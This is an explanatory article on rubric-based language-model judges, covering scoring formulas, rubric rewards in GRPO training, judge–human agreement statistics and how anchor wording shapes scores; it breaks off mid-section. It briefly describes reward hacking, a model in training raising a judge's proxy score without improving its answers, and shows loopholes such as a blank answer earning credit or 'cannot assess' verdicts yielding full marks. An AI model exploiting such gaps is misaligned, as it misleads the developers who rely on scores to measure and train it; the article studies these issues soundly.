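# Writing score anchors for language-model judges: the top level, the choice of criteria, and how rubrics are gamed

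## How a language model scores an answer against a rubric

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading a piece of work, usually with a weight for each criterion and sometimes with a description of each score level. Teachers have graded essays and exams with rubrics for decades, and language models now use them too. One model writes an answer, and another model, the judge, compares the answer with the rubric and returns verdicts that add up to a score. Judges are used because many answers cannot be checked mechanically. A program can run tests on code or compare a number with the known solution, but it cannot check whether a medical explanation leaves out something the patient needed.

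Earlier automatic metrics counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer. These metrics tended to track human preferences poorly, according to Wolfe's overview of the field, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, researchers began asking language models to grade answers, either by picking the better of two or by giving a single answer a mark, say from 1 to 10. Rubrics came into use gradually, as people wrote longer and more specific instructions for their judges.

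### One answer, three criteria

Suppose a hospital board must decide whether to stock a new heart drug, and a manager asks a model for a one-page summary of the drug's trial. In the trial, 16% of patients on the drug returned to hospital within a year, compared with 20% on placebo, and 3% had serious bleeding. The summary fits on a page and gives the readmission figures clearly, but it doesn't mention the bleeding.

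The judge receives the manager's request, the summary and the rubric. In the open-source grading framework that Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe, it answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" for each criterion and adds a sentence or two of explanation. With three criteria the result might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Weight earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the main result and its size | 1.0 | met | 1.0 |
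| Reports the serious side effects | 0.7 | unmet | 0 |
| Keeps to one page | 0.3 | met | 0.3 |

The score is the weight earned divided by the total weight:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The summary gets 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this formula, with the weights in the table for "essential", "important" and "optional" criteria. Each prompt had its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and dividing by the total weight puts short and long rubrics on the same scale from 0 to 1. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) still lists the plain or weighted sum as the default, although there are more elaborate ways to combine verdicts.

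An answer's score also depends on how the formula handles penalties. Suppose the rubric also has a penalty of 0.5 for recommending a purchase that the trial does not support. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts the penalty when the fault occurs, divides by the positive weights alone, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. The summary then keeps its 0.65 if it makes no such recommendation and drops to 0.40 if it does. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for each fault avoided and divides by all the weights, so the same two cases score 0.72 and 0.52. A blank sheet, which meets the one-page limit, would score 0.15 under the first formula and 0.32 under the second.

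"Cannot assess" raises a similar problem. If the judge cannot tell whether the summary covers side effects and the software skips that criterion, its weight is dropped from both the numerator and the denominator, and the summary scores 1.3 / 1.3, or full marks. Counting the criterion as unmet returns the score to 0.65. *Autorubric* offers both options.

### Yes/no criteria and ordered levels

The criterion "Reports the serious side effects" does not suit a yes/no score very well, because one summary may give the bleeding rate while another may say only that some patients bled. An ordered criterion can capture this difference by giving 0 for no mention, 0.5 for a mention without figures, and 1 for a mention with figures. The vague summary then scores (1.0 + 0.35 + 0.3) / 2.0, or 0.825. With a yes/no criterion, it would score either 0.65 or 1.00. A level's anchor is the text or example that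 defines it.

The extra information comes with some loss of precision. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 chatbot conversations that had reference labels. On the one yes/no criterion, factual accuracy, the judge matched the label 87% of the time. On four ordered criteria, it matched 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Exact matches are harder when there are more levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a single yes/no criterion is weak evidence about yes/no criteria in general.

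### One call or many

A judge can score each criterion in a separate call to the model or score them all in one call. The usual argument for separate calls is that they avoid the halo effect, known from human graders, in which a strong impression on one criterion influences the verdicts on the rest. The argument for a single call is that it is cheaper. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on Brazilian Portuguese chats, puts all the criteria for a question into one call so that the judge processes the conversation only once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three inexpensive judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek both ways. Separate calls cost only about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, even though they require one call per criterion, and the paper's main conclusions held in both modes.

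Individual verdicts do change, however. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two modes on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in both modes on 89% of criteria. But an answer may be judged on ten criteria, so at least one verdict is likely to change, and only 36% of answers got the same verdicts on every criterion. Random variation does not explain these changes, since repeat runs in the same mode agreed at least 98% of the time. The experiment compared the model with itself and with GPT-4.1, not with people, so it does not show whether the separate verdicts are more accurate.

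The judge can also score an answer without giving a verdict on each criterion. It gets the whole rubric as guidance and returns one overall mark, deciding for itself how to weigh the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and in their training experiments in medicine and science it did best overall, ahead of the weighted sum. However, it leaves no record of which criterion an answer missed.

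### Measuring systems and training them

Developers use rubric scores to compare systems and to train them. To compare systems, they give each one the same prompts and average its scores into a benchmark result. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three research assistants this way on 65 questions about AI research, using a total of 931 weighted yes/no criteria. OpenAI's system averaged 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it. Both judges ranked Google's system first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only with Sonnet as judge.

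Rubrics were used mostly for evaluation until mid-2025, when Gunjal and colleagues, among others, began using the scores as rewards in training. By 2026 the practice had reached large commercial models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it replaced conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a judging model on tasks that are hard to verify. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also find signs of rubric-like criteria in the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3.

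In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer receives a number, the reward, and an update to the model makes high-reward answers more likely. Much of the rubric work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of answers: 64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *Rubrics as Rewards*, 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The judge scores every answer. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage:

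Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four summaries of the drug trial score 0.50, 0.65, 0.85 and 1.00. Their average is 0.75, and their advantages are about −1.3, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.3. The summary that left out the bleeding scored 0.65, so training makes it less likely, but it would have become more likely in a group whose average was below 0.65.

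If all four summaries score 1.00, or all four score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this formally. In the mathematics training behind *DAPO* (2025), the number of prompts on which every answer was correct kept rising as the model improved, so *DAPO* sampled extra prompts and discarded those on which all answers succeeded or all failed. When every mathematics answer is correct, the answers really are tied, but four summaries can meet all three criteria in a rubric and still differ a good deal in how well they would serve the board.

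The training judge is the model whose scores serve as the reward. Researchers often use a different model, the reference judge, only to check the results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, Doubao-mini supplied the rewards and DeepSeek-V4-Pro checked the results. A second judge is useful because the training judge's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people want, and a model can learn to raise the score without improving its answers (reward hacking). The choice of training judge also affects the outcome. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports training runs in medicine and science that differed only in which of five models was the judge, and the trained models' scores varied substantially.

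### Checking a judge against people

Researchers test how well a judge grades by having people grade the same answers and comparing the results. The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the share of cases in which the judge picks the same level as the people did, but it can be very misleading. On HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch tried a rule that ignores the reply and always gives a fixed level. This rule matched the human label 60% of the time, compared with 39% to 55% for the three language-model judges.

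Quadratic-weighted kappa corrects for agreement of that kind, and it also treats a near miss more gently than a wide one. One takes the average squared distance between the judge's level and the human level, and divides it by the average squared distance that would result from pairing the judge's levels with the human levels at random:

κ = 1 − (observed squared distance) / (squared distance under random pairing)

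Perfect agreement gives 1. The rule that always gives the same level gets 0, because shuffling its levels changes nothing.

The offset is the judge's mean level minus the human mean level. It shows whether a judge is harsh or lenient, which exact agreement and kappa do not. Suppose people place four summaries at levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 of a five-level scale, and the judge places them at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Exact agreement is zero, even though the judge ranks the summaries in the same order as people do. The squared distance is 1 for every summary, against an average of 3.5 under random pairing, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or about 0.71. The offset is −1 because the judge places each summary one level lower than people do.

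Real judges can be off by a similar amount and rank answers less accurately. In the same study, human raters put 36% of their grades for English learners' essays at levels 4 and 5. None of five judges (the three language models and two versions of a cheaper classifier) put more than 4.2% there. The language models matched the human level in 14% to 30% of cases, while one human rater matched the others in 51%. Rao and Callison-Burch list several possible causes, including a tendency to avoid the top levels and grading conventions that the raters knew but the judges' instructions omitted. Their data cannot separate these causes. Rounding also explains some of the gap. Nearly half the human averages on these essays fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up. For a second classifier, rounding down instead moved the offset from −0.46 to almost zero.

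Nor are judges always harsh: on the 100 chatbot conversations in *Autorubric*, Gemini 3 Flash scored answers 0.17 too high on average.

A second judge is a poor substitute for human graders in these checks. On all seven of the study's collections with ordered criteria, the judges agreed with one another more than with the people. On the learners' essays, the average kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judge and human label. People also disagree with each other, so it is fairer to compare a judge's agreement with people to the agreement among people. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on a method for building medical models, tested the open model Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. On a measure that weights "met" and "not met" equally, the model scored 0.698 against the physicians' labels, while the physicians, each scored against the others,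 reached 0.672.

An offset matters most when someone compares scores from different judges or checks a score against a fixed threshold. *MeditronFO* also reports that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria but gave scores 6.4 points lower on its broader consensus criteria, so no single correction would put the two judges on the same scale. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes an offset that is the same for every answer in the group but not one that grows with quality. For example, if the judge gives both level-5 and level-4 summaries a 4, they earn the same reward.

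## What an anchor is and how its form changes scores

Anchors define where one score level ends and the next begins. If a judge gives a 4 to both level-4 and level-5 summaries, that boundary may be unclear to it. For the criterion "Reports the serious side effects", the anchor for full credit might require "a mention with figures", and changing that anchor can change the judge's verdicts. The criterion's weight in a weighted sum is applied after the judge has given its verdicts, so changing the weight does not affect them. The same is true of a threshold, which is a cut on the finished score, such as a rule that the manager sends back every summary below 0.80.

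### Five ways to describe one level

Suppose the side-effects criterion has five levels, and level 4 is for a summary that gives the bleeding rate on the drug but not on placebo, so the board can't tell how much of the bleeding the drug caused. A rubric writer could describe that level in at least five ways.

| Form | Anchor for level 4 | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare number | "4" | Nothing |
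| Adjective | "Good" | Only that the level sits below "excellent" |
| Observable behaviour | "Gives the rate of serious bleeding on the drug but not on placebo" | Whether each figure is there |
| Worked example | A sample summary with the line "Serious bleeding occurred in 3% of patients on the drug" | How closely the new summary resembles the sample |
| Comparison with a population | "Better than 80% of trial summaries" | Nothing, unless it also sees the other summaries |

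The behavioural anchor is the easiest to check, but it covers only the cases its writer foresaw. If a summary reports that bleeding was three times as common as on placebo but gives no rates, the judge has to guess which score fits. The judge also needs the trial report to check whether a figure in the summary is right.

A worked example carries more information than a description, but the judge has to work out which of its features matter. If the example is long, the judge may reward length. Population anchors, the best known being "top 1%", are hard to apply because the judge usually sees one summary at a time and can compare it only with the impression of typical summaries it got from training. None of the experiments below tested population anchors.

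### What human raters taught about scales

Psychologists ran into these problems with human raters. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. They asked head nurses for examples of how nurses behave at different levels of performance, then had other nurses sort the examples back under the qualities they were supposed to illustrate. They dropped examples that the second group could not place consistently.

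Good wording may not fix a rubric with a bad layout. In Western Australia's school tests, about 200 raters a year marked some 87,000 pupils' stories on nine criteria, most of them with levels from 0 to 7. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, found that the totals bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for all ones, all twos and all threes. A halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a pupil shapes every mark, could not be the main cause, because the pattern persisted when nine different raters each marked a single criterion without seeing the other marks. Rewriting level descriptions that overlapped helped only a little.

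The testing team then read about 100 stories and gave each criterion as many levels as it could tell apart, from three for paragraphing to seven for vocabulary. The bunching disappeared. Humphry and Heldsinger blame it on the grid, in which every criterion has the same number of levels. Raters fall back on a common pattern when a criterion has more levels than they can distinguish, and they lose distinctions they could have made when it has too few. The redesign also changed some criteria and descriptions, so the number of levels was not the only difference.

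The new rubric looked slightly less reliable on the usual index, which fell from about 0.96 to 0.94, but halo-like marking inflates this index because criteria that all get the same mark look consistent. In a separate study, scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.92 with a ranking that judges built from pairwise comparisons. If model judges respond to a grid as the raters did in the one-rater-per-criterion experiment, scoring each criterion in a separate call will not remove the halo.

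### How long the scale should be

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six collections, including SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries. The measure was the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

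ICC = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(raters) + V(noise))

V stands for variance. A rater who is harsher than the others lowers the ICC even if their rankings match. The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10.

The results don't show that shorter scales are better, since 0–100 did not come last. The best scale also varied by task: it was 0–10 for chat answers, with 0.570 against 0.517 on 0–5, and 0–100 for sentence similarity. Part of the weakness of 0–10 came from the human raters. Agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six women hardly changed. The study provides little evidence about anchors because it mainly tested bare numbers. Everyone could give fractions on every scale, and most of the prompts gave only the two ends of the range.

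There is firmer evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable. When the open model Mistral-7B scored the SummEval summaries on all three scales, agreement between its own scores was only 0.597 after conversion to a common range. For toxicity ratings, where the signal is clearer, agreement was 0.972.

Extra levels are also wasted if the judge doesn't use them. Rao and Callison-Burch, citing research from 2023, warn that a model's direct scores can pile up on one label, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and come back as whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. G-Eval, a judging method from that year, gets round the ties by weighting each possible mark by the probability the model assigns to it:

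score = Σ p(s) × s

When scores are weighted by probability, a judge that puts 60% on a 3 and 40% on a 4 gives 3.4, so two summaries that would both have received a 3 can get different scores. The weighting does not clarify what a 3 means.

### Whether describing the levels helps

*Evaluating the Evaluator*, by Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, reports the most direct test of anchor wording. It compared three versions of a judge prompt. The first had a 1–5 scale with only the ends labeled, "bad" and "very good". The second added the name of the criterion, and the third added a definition and a description of every level. On eight datasets with human ratings, naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with those ratings from 0.414 to 0.468. Adding the definition and level descriptions raised it only to 0.469.

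Among the other models, the small Llama 3 8B improved from 0.294 to 0.352 with the level descriptions, while Phi-3 Medium dropped from 0.367 to 0.334. Across models, the descriptions helped most on two collections of short stories, which were scored on some unusual criteria, such as surprise. A large model probably already has a workable idea of coherence, so a description adds little, whereas "surprise" could mean many things. The anchors were also rather loose. For a story's logic, level 3 meant that it "roughly makes sense" and level 4 that it "largely makes sense", with one or two exceptions. All the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

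Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed the descriptions instead. Six judge configurations, built from two inexpensive models, graded model-written answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. The ICC among judges was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the exam board's official answer, without the criteria and levels. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the ICC fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still separate the answers to the mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third of its previous size.

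This is strong evidence that a reference answer, where one exists, can replace a detailed rubric. Three of the twelve questions were essays for which the board publishes no answer. On these, the judges put all six writers within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance they had, including a rubric with 26 levels. No human marked the answers, so the essays may have been that similar, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. The drug summary falls in between, because a judge can check its figures against the trial report but has no official answer to show whether it tells the board what it needs.

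Lin also shows that a low ICC can mean either that the judges are inconsistent or that the answers all get nearly the same mark. On six questions without a published rubric, the ICC was only 0.466, compared with more than 0.94 elsewhere, yet the judges disagreed about individual answers no more than usual. The ICC was lower because scores varied less between answers, and that variation is the numerator of the formula. Suppose rater differences and noise together have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the scores' standard deviation is 0.043, the ICC is about 0.43, with the same amount of disagreement.

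### Longer rubrics and worked examples

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared a single prompt containing the experts' rubric with four more elaborate methods. One had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, another split it into weighted sub-criteria, a third scored a list of required items one by one, and the last tuned the prompt automatically on synthetic examples. The table gives GPT-4.1's average distance from the expert scores as a fraction of the scale, so lower is better.

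| Method | Student essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Weighted sub-criteria | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| One item at a time | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Automatically tuned prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

In the essay column, the first three methods differ by well under the margin of error. On replies to harmful requests, the rewritten rubric was far worse than the original. Smaller models sometimes did better with a simpler task. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it scored one item at a time. RAND's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points from the single rubric, compares stronger models with weaker ones that used the same rubric,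 so it measures the effect of model choice.

Worked examples have a somewhat better record. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash make 819 yes/no decisions about college chemistry answers. Five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 wrong decisions but making 32 correct ones wrong. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe two earlier studies with similar findings. In one, representative examples and added context tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. In the other, concrete examples helped, but having a model elaborate the criteria did harm.

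### Fixing the reading and asking for evidence

A judge may also interpret the same anchor differently from one answer to the next. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a three-stage method meant to prevent this. In the first stage, a model turns the rubric into a checklist with level descriptions and rules for evidence. The software then locks this version and uses it for every answer. In the second stage, the judge marks each checklist item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites passages that the software checks against the text. Four items marked 2, 2, 1 and 1 earn 6 of 8 points, or 0.75, which is level 4 on a five-level scale.

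The third stage uses 200 answers that people have already scored. A regression combines the judge's marks into one number, and the software converts this number to the human scale by rank. For example, an answer with a number higher than 70% of those in the human-scored set gets the human score at the 70th percentile. This is in effect a population anchor, except that the software has the population and can do the comparison.

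On student essays, GPT-4o-mini's quadratic-weighted kappa with human scores was 0.458 when it applied the rubric directly and 0.708 with RULERS. About a third of that gain comes from the final adjustment, a regression fitted to 200 human scores. When Hong and colleagues applied the same adjustment to the direct scores, kappa rose to 0.541. The rest of the gain can't be credited to the checklist alone, because the regression used several marks per essay in RULERS and only one in the control. On summaries with human ratings, a simpler checklist method beat RULERS with both Llama judges.

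Hong and colleagues also removed the stages one at a time. The essay kappa was 0.677 without the locked checklist, 0.683 without the evidence, and 0.657 without the conversion by rank. Each drop is smaller than the standard error of the reduced version, although the three other collections show drops in the same direction. The evidence check confirms only that the quoted words are in the summary. A judge can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real sentence, and no quotation can show that the bleeding rate is missing. Locking the checklist also preserves any mistake in the original rubric.

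### Consistent scores and correct scores

People often say that anchors make scores reliable. This can mean that the scores are consistent, so a second run or a second judge would give the same ones, or that they are correct, so they match the scores that the people whose standard counts would give. Han and Kim measured both. They had five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score answers clause by clause, then had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of other clauses with the same instructions.

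On the SummEval summaries, the clearer wording increased agreement among the raters. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters corrected for chance, rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other clauses had almost no effect. The clearer wording brought no clear improvement in agreement with the expert ratings. Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of scores rank the same items, changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. The control rubric was slightly closer to the experts, at 0.516 against 0.494, though that difference could be chance. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the rewriting produced no clear gain in either kind of agreement.

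Han and Kim's explanation is that a rewrite can settle whether "serious side effects" includes a drop in blood pressure, which brings the judges into agreement. But an editor who never sees a human score can't know which reading the human raters had in mind. Judges can also misapply clear wording. One medical criterion counted as met only if the reply contained no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 generated a correct explanation of how a reply had failed this test, then marked the criterion as met. An anchor that describes what a good answer does would at least avoid that kind of reversal.

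On the learners' essays, judges agreed with each other more than with people, but the gap varies by criterion. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Judge with judge | Person with person | Judge with person |
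|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| Sounds acceptable in the language | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Free of invented content | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |

On the first criterion, agreement between the judges and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On the other two criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high, even though the judges agreed with each other about as much as the people did.

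A small model shows how this can happen. Each judge's score is the sum of what people value, a preference all the judges share, and random noise, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. Each person's score is the sum of what people value and noise, each with a variance of 1. Two judges then correlate at 0.50, as do two people, but a judge and a person correlate at only 0.35. Averaging more judges reduces their noise but not their shared preference, so the average's correlation with what people value cannot exceed 0.71.

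Judges can also learn to use the whole scale without ranking answers much better. Mukherjee and colleagues measure the correlation between two sets of scores as an angle, where 90° means no correlation and a smaller angle means a higher one. On health questions, fine-tuning three open models on human ratings widened the spread of their scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly more than the human spread, but the angle to the human scores only fell from 87.7° to 87.1°.

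Anchors can therefore make scores more consistent, though how much depends on the task and the judge, and the level descriptions added almost nothing for GPT-4 Turbo and Lin's judges. Making scores more correct seems to require information the judge doesn't already have, such as the official exam answers or the 200 human scores in RULERS. A rewrite by another model adds little such information. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the raters' instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

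It matters whose labels these are. SummEval includes ratings of the same 1,600 summaries by three experts and five crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they were not just noise, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. For the drug summary, a pharmacist and a finance director might well disagree about whether a missing placebo rate should lower the score by one level or three, and the hospital has to decide whose answer goes into the anchor.

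## Writing the description of the top level

Once the hospital has decided whose judgement counts, someone has to write the top anchor, which describes what earns a 5. A person or a model must be able to write an answer that meets it. Today's typical answer should fall short of it, since otherwise a better answer couldn't score higher. The anchor should also name something visible in the answer, because a judge with nothing definite to look for falls back on a general impression.

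When an anchor does not do one of these things, no answers reach the top level, so many reach it that the scale no longer ranks them (a ceiling), or judges cannot agree on which answers have reached it.

If the judge never uses the top level of a criterion, that criterion's effective weight falls unnoticed. The side-effects criterion has a weight of 0.7, and its five levels are worth 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the judge never goes above level 3, a flawless account of the bleeding scores 0.35 instead of 0.7, and a perfect summary scores 1.65 / 2.0, or 0.825. A criterion is also less useful when most summaries reach the top level, because it can't distinguish between them. If 90% of summaries reach level 5, two summaries picked at random tie at that level 81% of the time.

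Level 5 may be empty because the anchor is out of reach or because nobody has yet written a good summary. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, so one also needs summaries whose quality people have already established.

### Essays that hardly ever reached level 4

The learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study included such answers. Students in grades 8 to 12 wrote the 258 essays, and two trained raters marked them on six traits, including cohesion and grammar. None of the five judges gave a 4 or 5 more than 4.2% of the time, while 36.3% of the human labels were at those levels. Rounding the labels up explains only part of that gap, because 25.4% of the raters' individual marks were 4 or 5, six times the highest rate for any judge.

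The judges also marked low at the bottom of the scale. The human raters used level 1 in 11 of 3,096 ratings, while the judges used it for between 30 and 376 of 1,548 marks. All five judges did best when Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every mark. Exact agreement with the labels was then between 46.8% and 59.6%, compared with 51.4% between the two human raters. They chose the shift on the same essays they tested it on, which inflates the agreement somewhat. Still, the number of 1s suggests that the judges marked low in general, rather than only avoiding 4s and 5s.

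One explanation is the wording of the levels. The five grammar levels differ mainly in a word or two about how many errors there are: errors "throughout", "many" errors, "some", "minimal", and "few or no". The criterion sentence that Rao and Callison-Burch wrote for the judges added that level 5 meant "native-like facility". A rater trained on learners' essays knows roughly how many mistakes count as "some" for a teenager learning English. A judge that has only the words may compare the essay with native writing, where "some errors" is already poor. Both raters placed one essay at level 2 for grammar, and all five judges placed it at level 1. Gemini 3.8 Flash's explanation reported errors in virtually every clause and matched them to "throughout", which is hard to call wrong on the text alone.

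On grammar, the judges matched the human label for 0.4% to 19.0% of essays, compared with 50.4% for a human rater. On cohesion, they matched it for 35.8% to 44.6%, compared with 45.3%. The level descriptions for cohesion name things a reader can point to, such as transitional words and phrases. The "native-like" phrase appears in both criteria, so it alone can't explain why the judges did so much worse on grammar, though it may cause more errors where the level descriptions offer little else to go on. With only six traits, other differences could also be responsible. For example, sorting the traits by the length of the criterion sentence also happens to sort them by one judge's accuracy.

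Results were similar on HelpSteer2, a second collection, which contains assistant replies. Four judges agreed best with people about the amount of detail in a reply, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.69. On the other three criteria, including correctness and coherence, kappa was at most 0.33.

### Why the judges marked low

Rao and Callison-Burch consider several explanations besides the missing knowledge of learners and the "native-like" phrase. Language models may penalise small errors that human graders forgive, as earlier research on essay marking found. They may tend to avoid giving top levels, or they may share assumptions from similar training data.

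Some other causes look unlikely. Random error in the human labels would make some of the judges' marks too high and others too low, but about 97% or more of each judge's mistakes were too low. The instructions to the language models can't be the common cause either, because Jev, the classifier in the study, never received them and still marked almost as low as the harshest language model. More expensive models from the same three vendors didn't solve the problem, matching the labels on only 19.6% to 27.6% of marks.

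A comparison between two sets of chat replies nearly isolates the effect of the missing conventions. Both sets were scored on whether a reply was engaging, with the same wording and the same three levels. In the first set, human raters gave the top level in 59.4% of ratings, and four judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the raters. In the second, the raters gave it in 34.7% of ratings, and the same judges scored at most 0.31 levels below them. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the raters graded each reply against others in its set, which the judges never saw. But a judge that tends to avoid top levels would produce the same pattern, because its scores would be furthest below the raters' where the raters used the top level most. The judges weren't harsher than the raters on every criterion. On a yes/no criterion in the second set, whether a reply was understandable, they passed most of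 the replies that the raters had failed.

Perplexity's Decider, a second classifier, is an exception. It returns probabilities for the permitted levels without writing an explanation. It got the same descriptions and no sample essays, yet one version matched the human label on 51.0% of marks, almost exactly the human rate. Its published list of training sources doesn't include these essays, and Rao and Callison-Burch don't explain the result. The Decider's success shows that the wording doesn't force a low mark. It is weaker evidence about the top anchor, since even the Decider put under 11% of marks at levels 4 and 5.

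Rao and Callison-Burch propose an experiment but did not run it. They would show the judges a sample essay for each level and rewrite the grammar scale to describe things a reader can see in an essay, without calling level 5 "native-like". They also suggest giving the judges' texts to untrained human readers. If those readers also marked low, the texts would be missing something that trained raters know. If they marked like the trained raters, the fault would lie with the judges. Testing the effect of "native-like" would require removing that phrase and changing nothing else.

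### Top levels that admit no fault

Many rubrics describe the best answer in absolute terms, such as error-free, complete or fully consistent. Another of Rao and Callison-Burch's collections, a set of answers to everyday questions, has a factuality scale whose top level is for answers that are "entirely accurate" and can serve as a trusted source. Human labelers put 50 of 120 answers at that level, while Jev put 12 of 118 there and the Decider put 70 of 117.

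In two cases that Rao and Callison-Burch quote, two of three raters gave the top level to an answer with a factual error. One answer said that LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes (most are LCD screens with LED backlights), and the other said that an SD card needs no power supply. The language-model judges identified both errors and gave each answer a lower level, which was correct by the wording of the scale. The raters had evidently applied a more lenient, unwritten standard.

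Judges can also be too lenient when the wording is absolute. In the same study, HelpSteer2's top level for coherence is just as absolute, yet all five judges gave it to several replies that people had placed one level lower. Whoever writes an absolute anchor therefore can't predict from the wording alone whether judges will be too strict or too lenient. It is better to state which errors are acceptable. Under "Contains no error that would change what the reader does", the television answer can get the top score, but an SD card answer that might make someone lose their photographs can't.

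Even a plain word like "depth" can imply a standard that the rubric doesn't state. One criterion for whole chatbot conversations reads "The system discusses topics in depth", with the levels no, somewhat and yes. Four of the five language-model judges each matched the human label on only one of 25 conversations, while individual human raters matched the other raters 58.4% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that people judged depth by what a chatbot conversation can offer. If so, the anchor should have said that depth meant depth for a chatbot.

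Raising every score by a fixed amount is a poor substitute for rewriting the level descriptions. On the learners' essays, Jev scored cohesion 0.62 levels too low and grammar 1.77 levels too low. Adding one level to every score would make the cohesion scores too high and still leave the grammar scores much too low. Rao and Callison-Burch note that their advice on wording rests on observation, since they never rewrote a level and measured the effect.

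### A crowd just below the top

An anchor that is too demanding can leave most answers on the level below it, as a small case from a practitioner shows. Easton's *Why your LLM gives everything an 8/10* describes a voting program for The Colony, a social network for AI agents. A language model scored each post from 1 to 10, and the program upvoted anything with a 9 or more. On the first run, 17 of 22 posts got an 8, and none got a 9.

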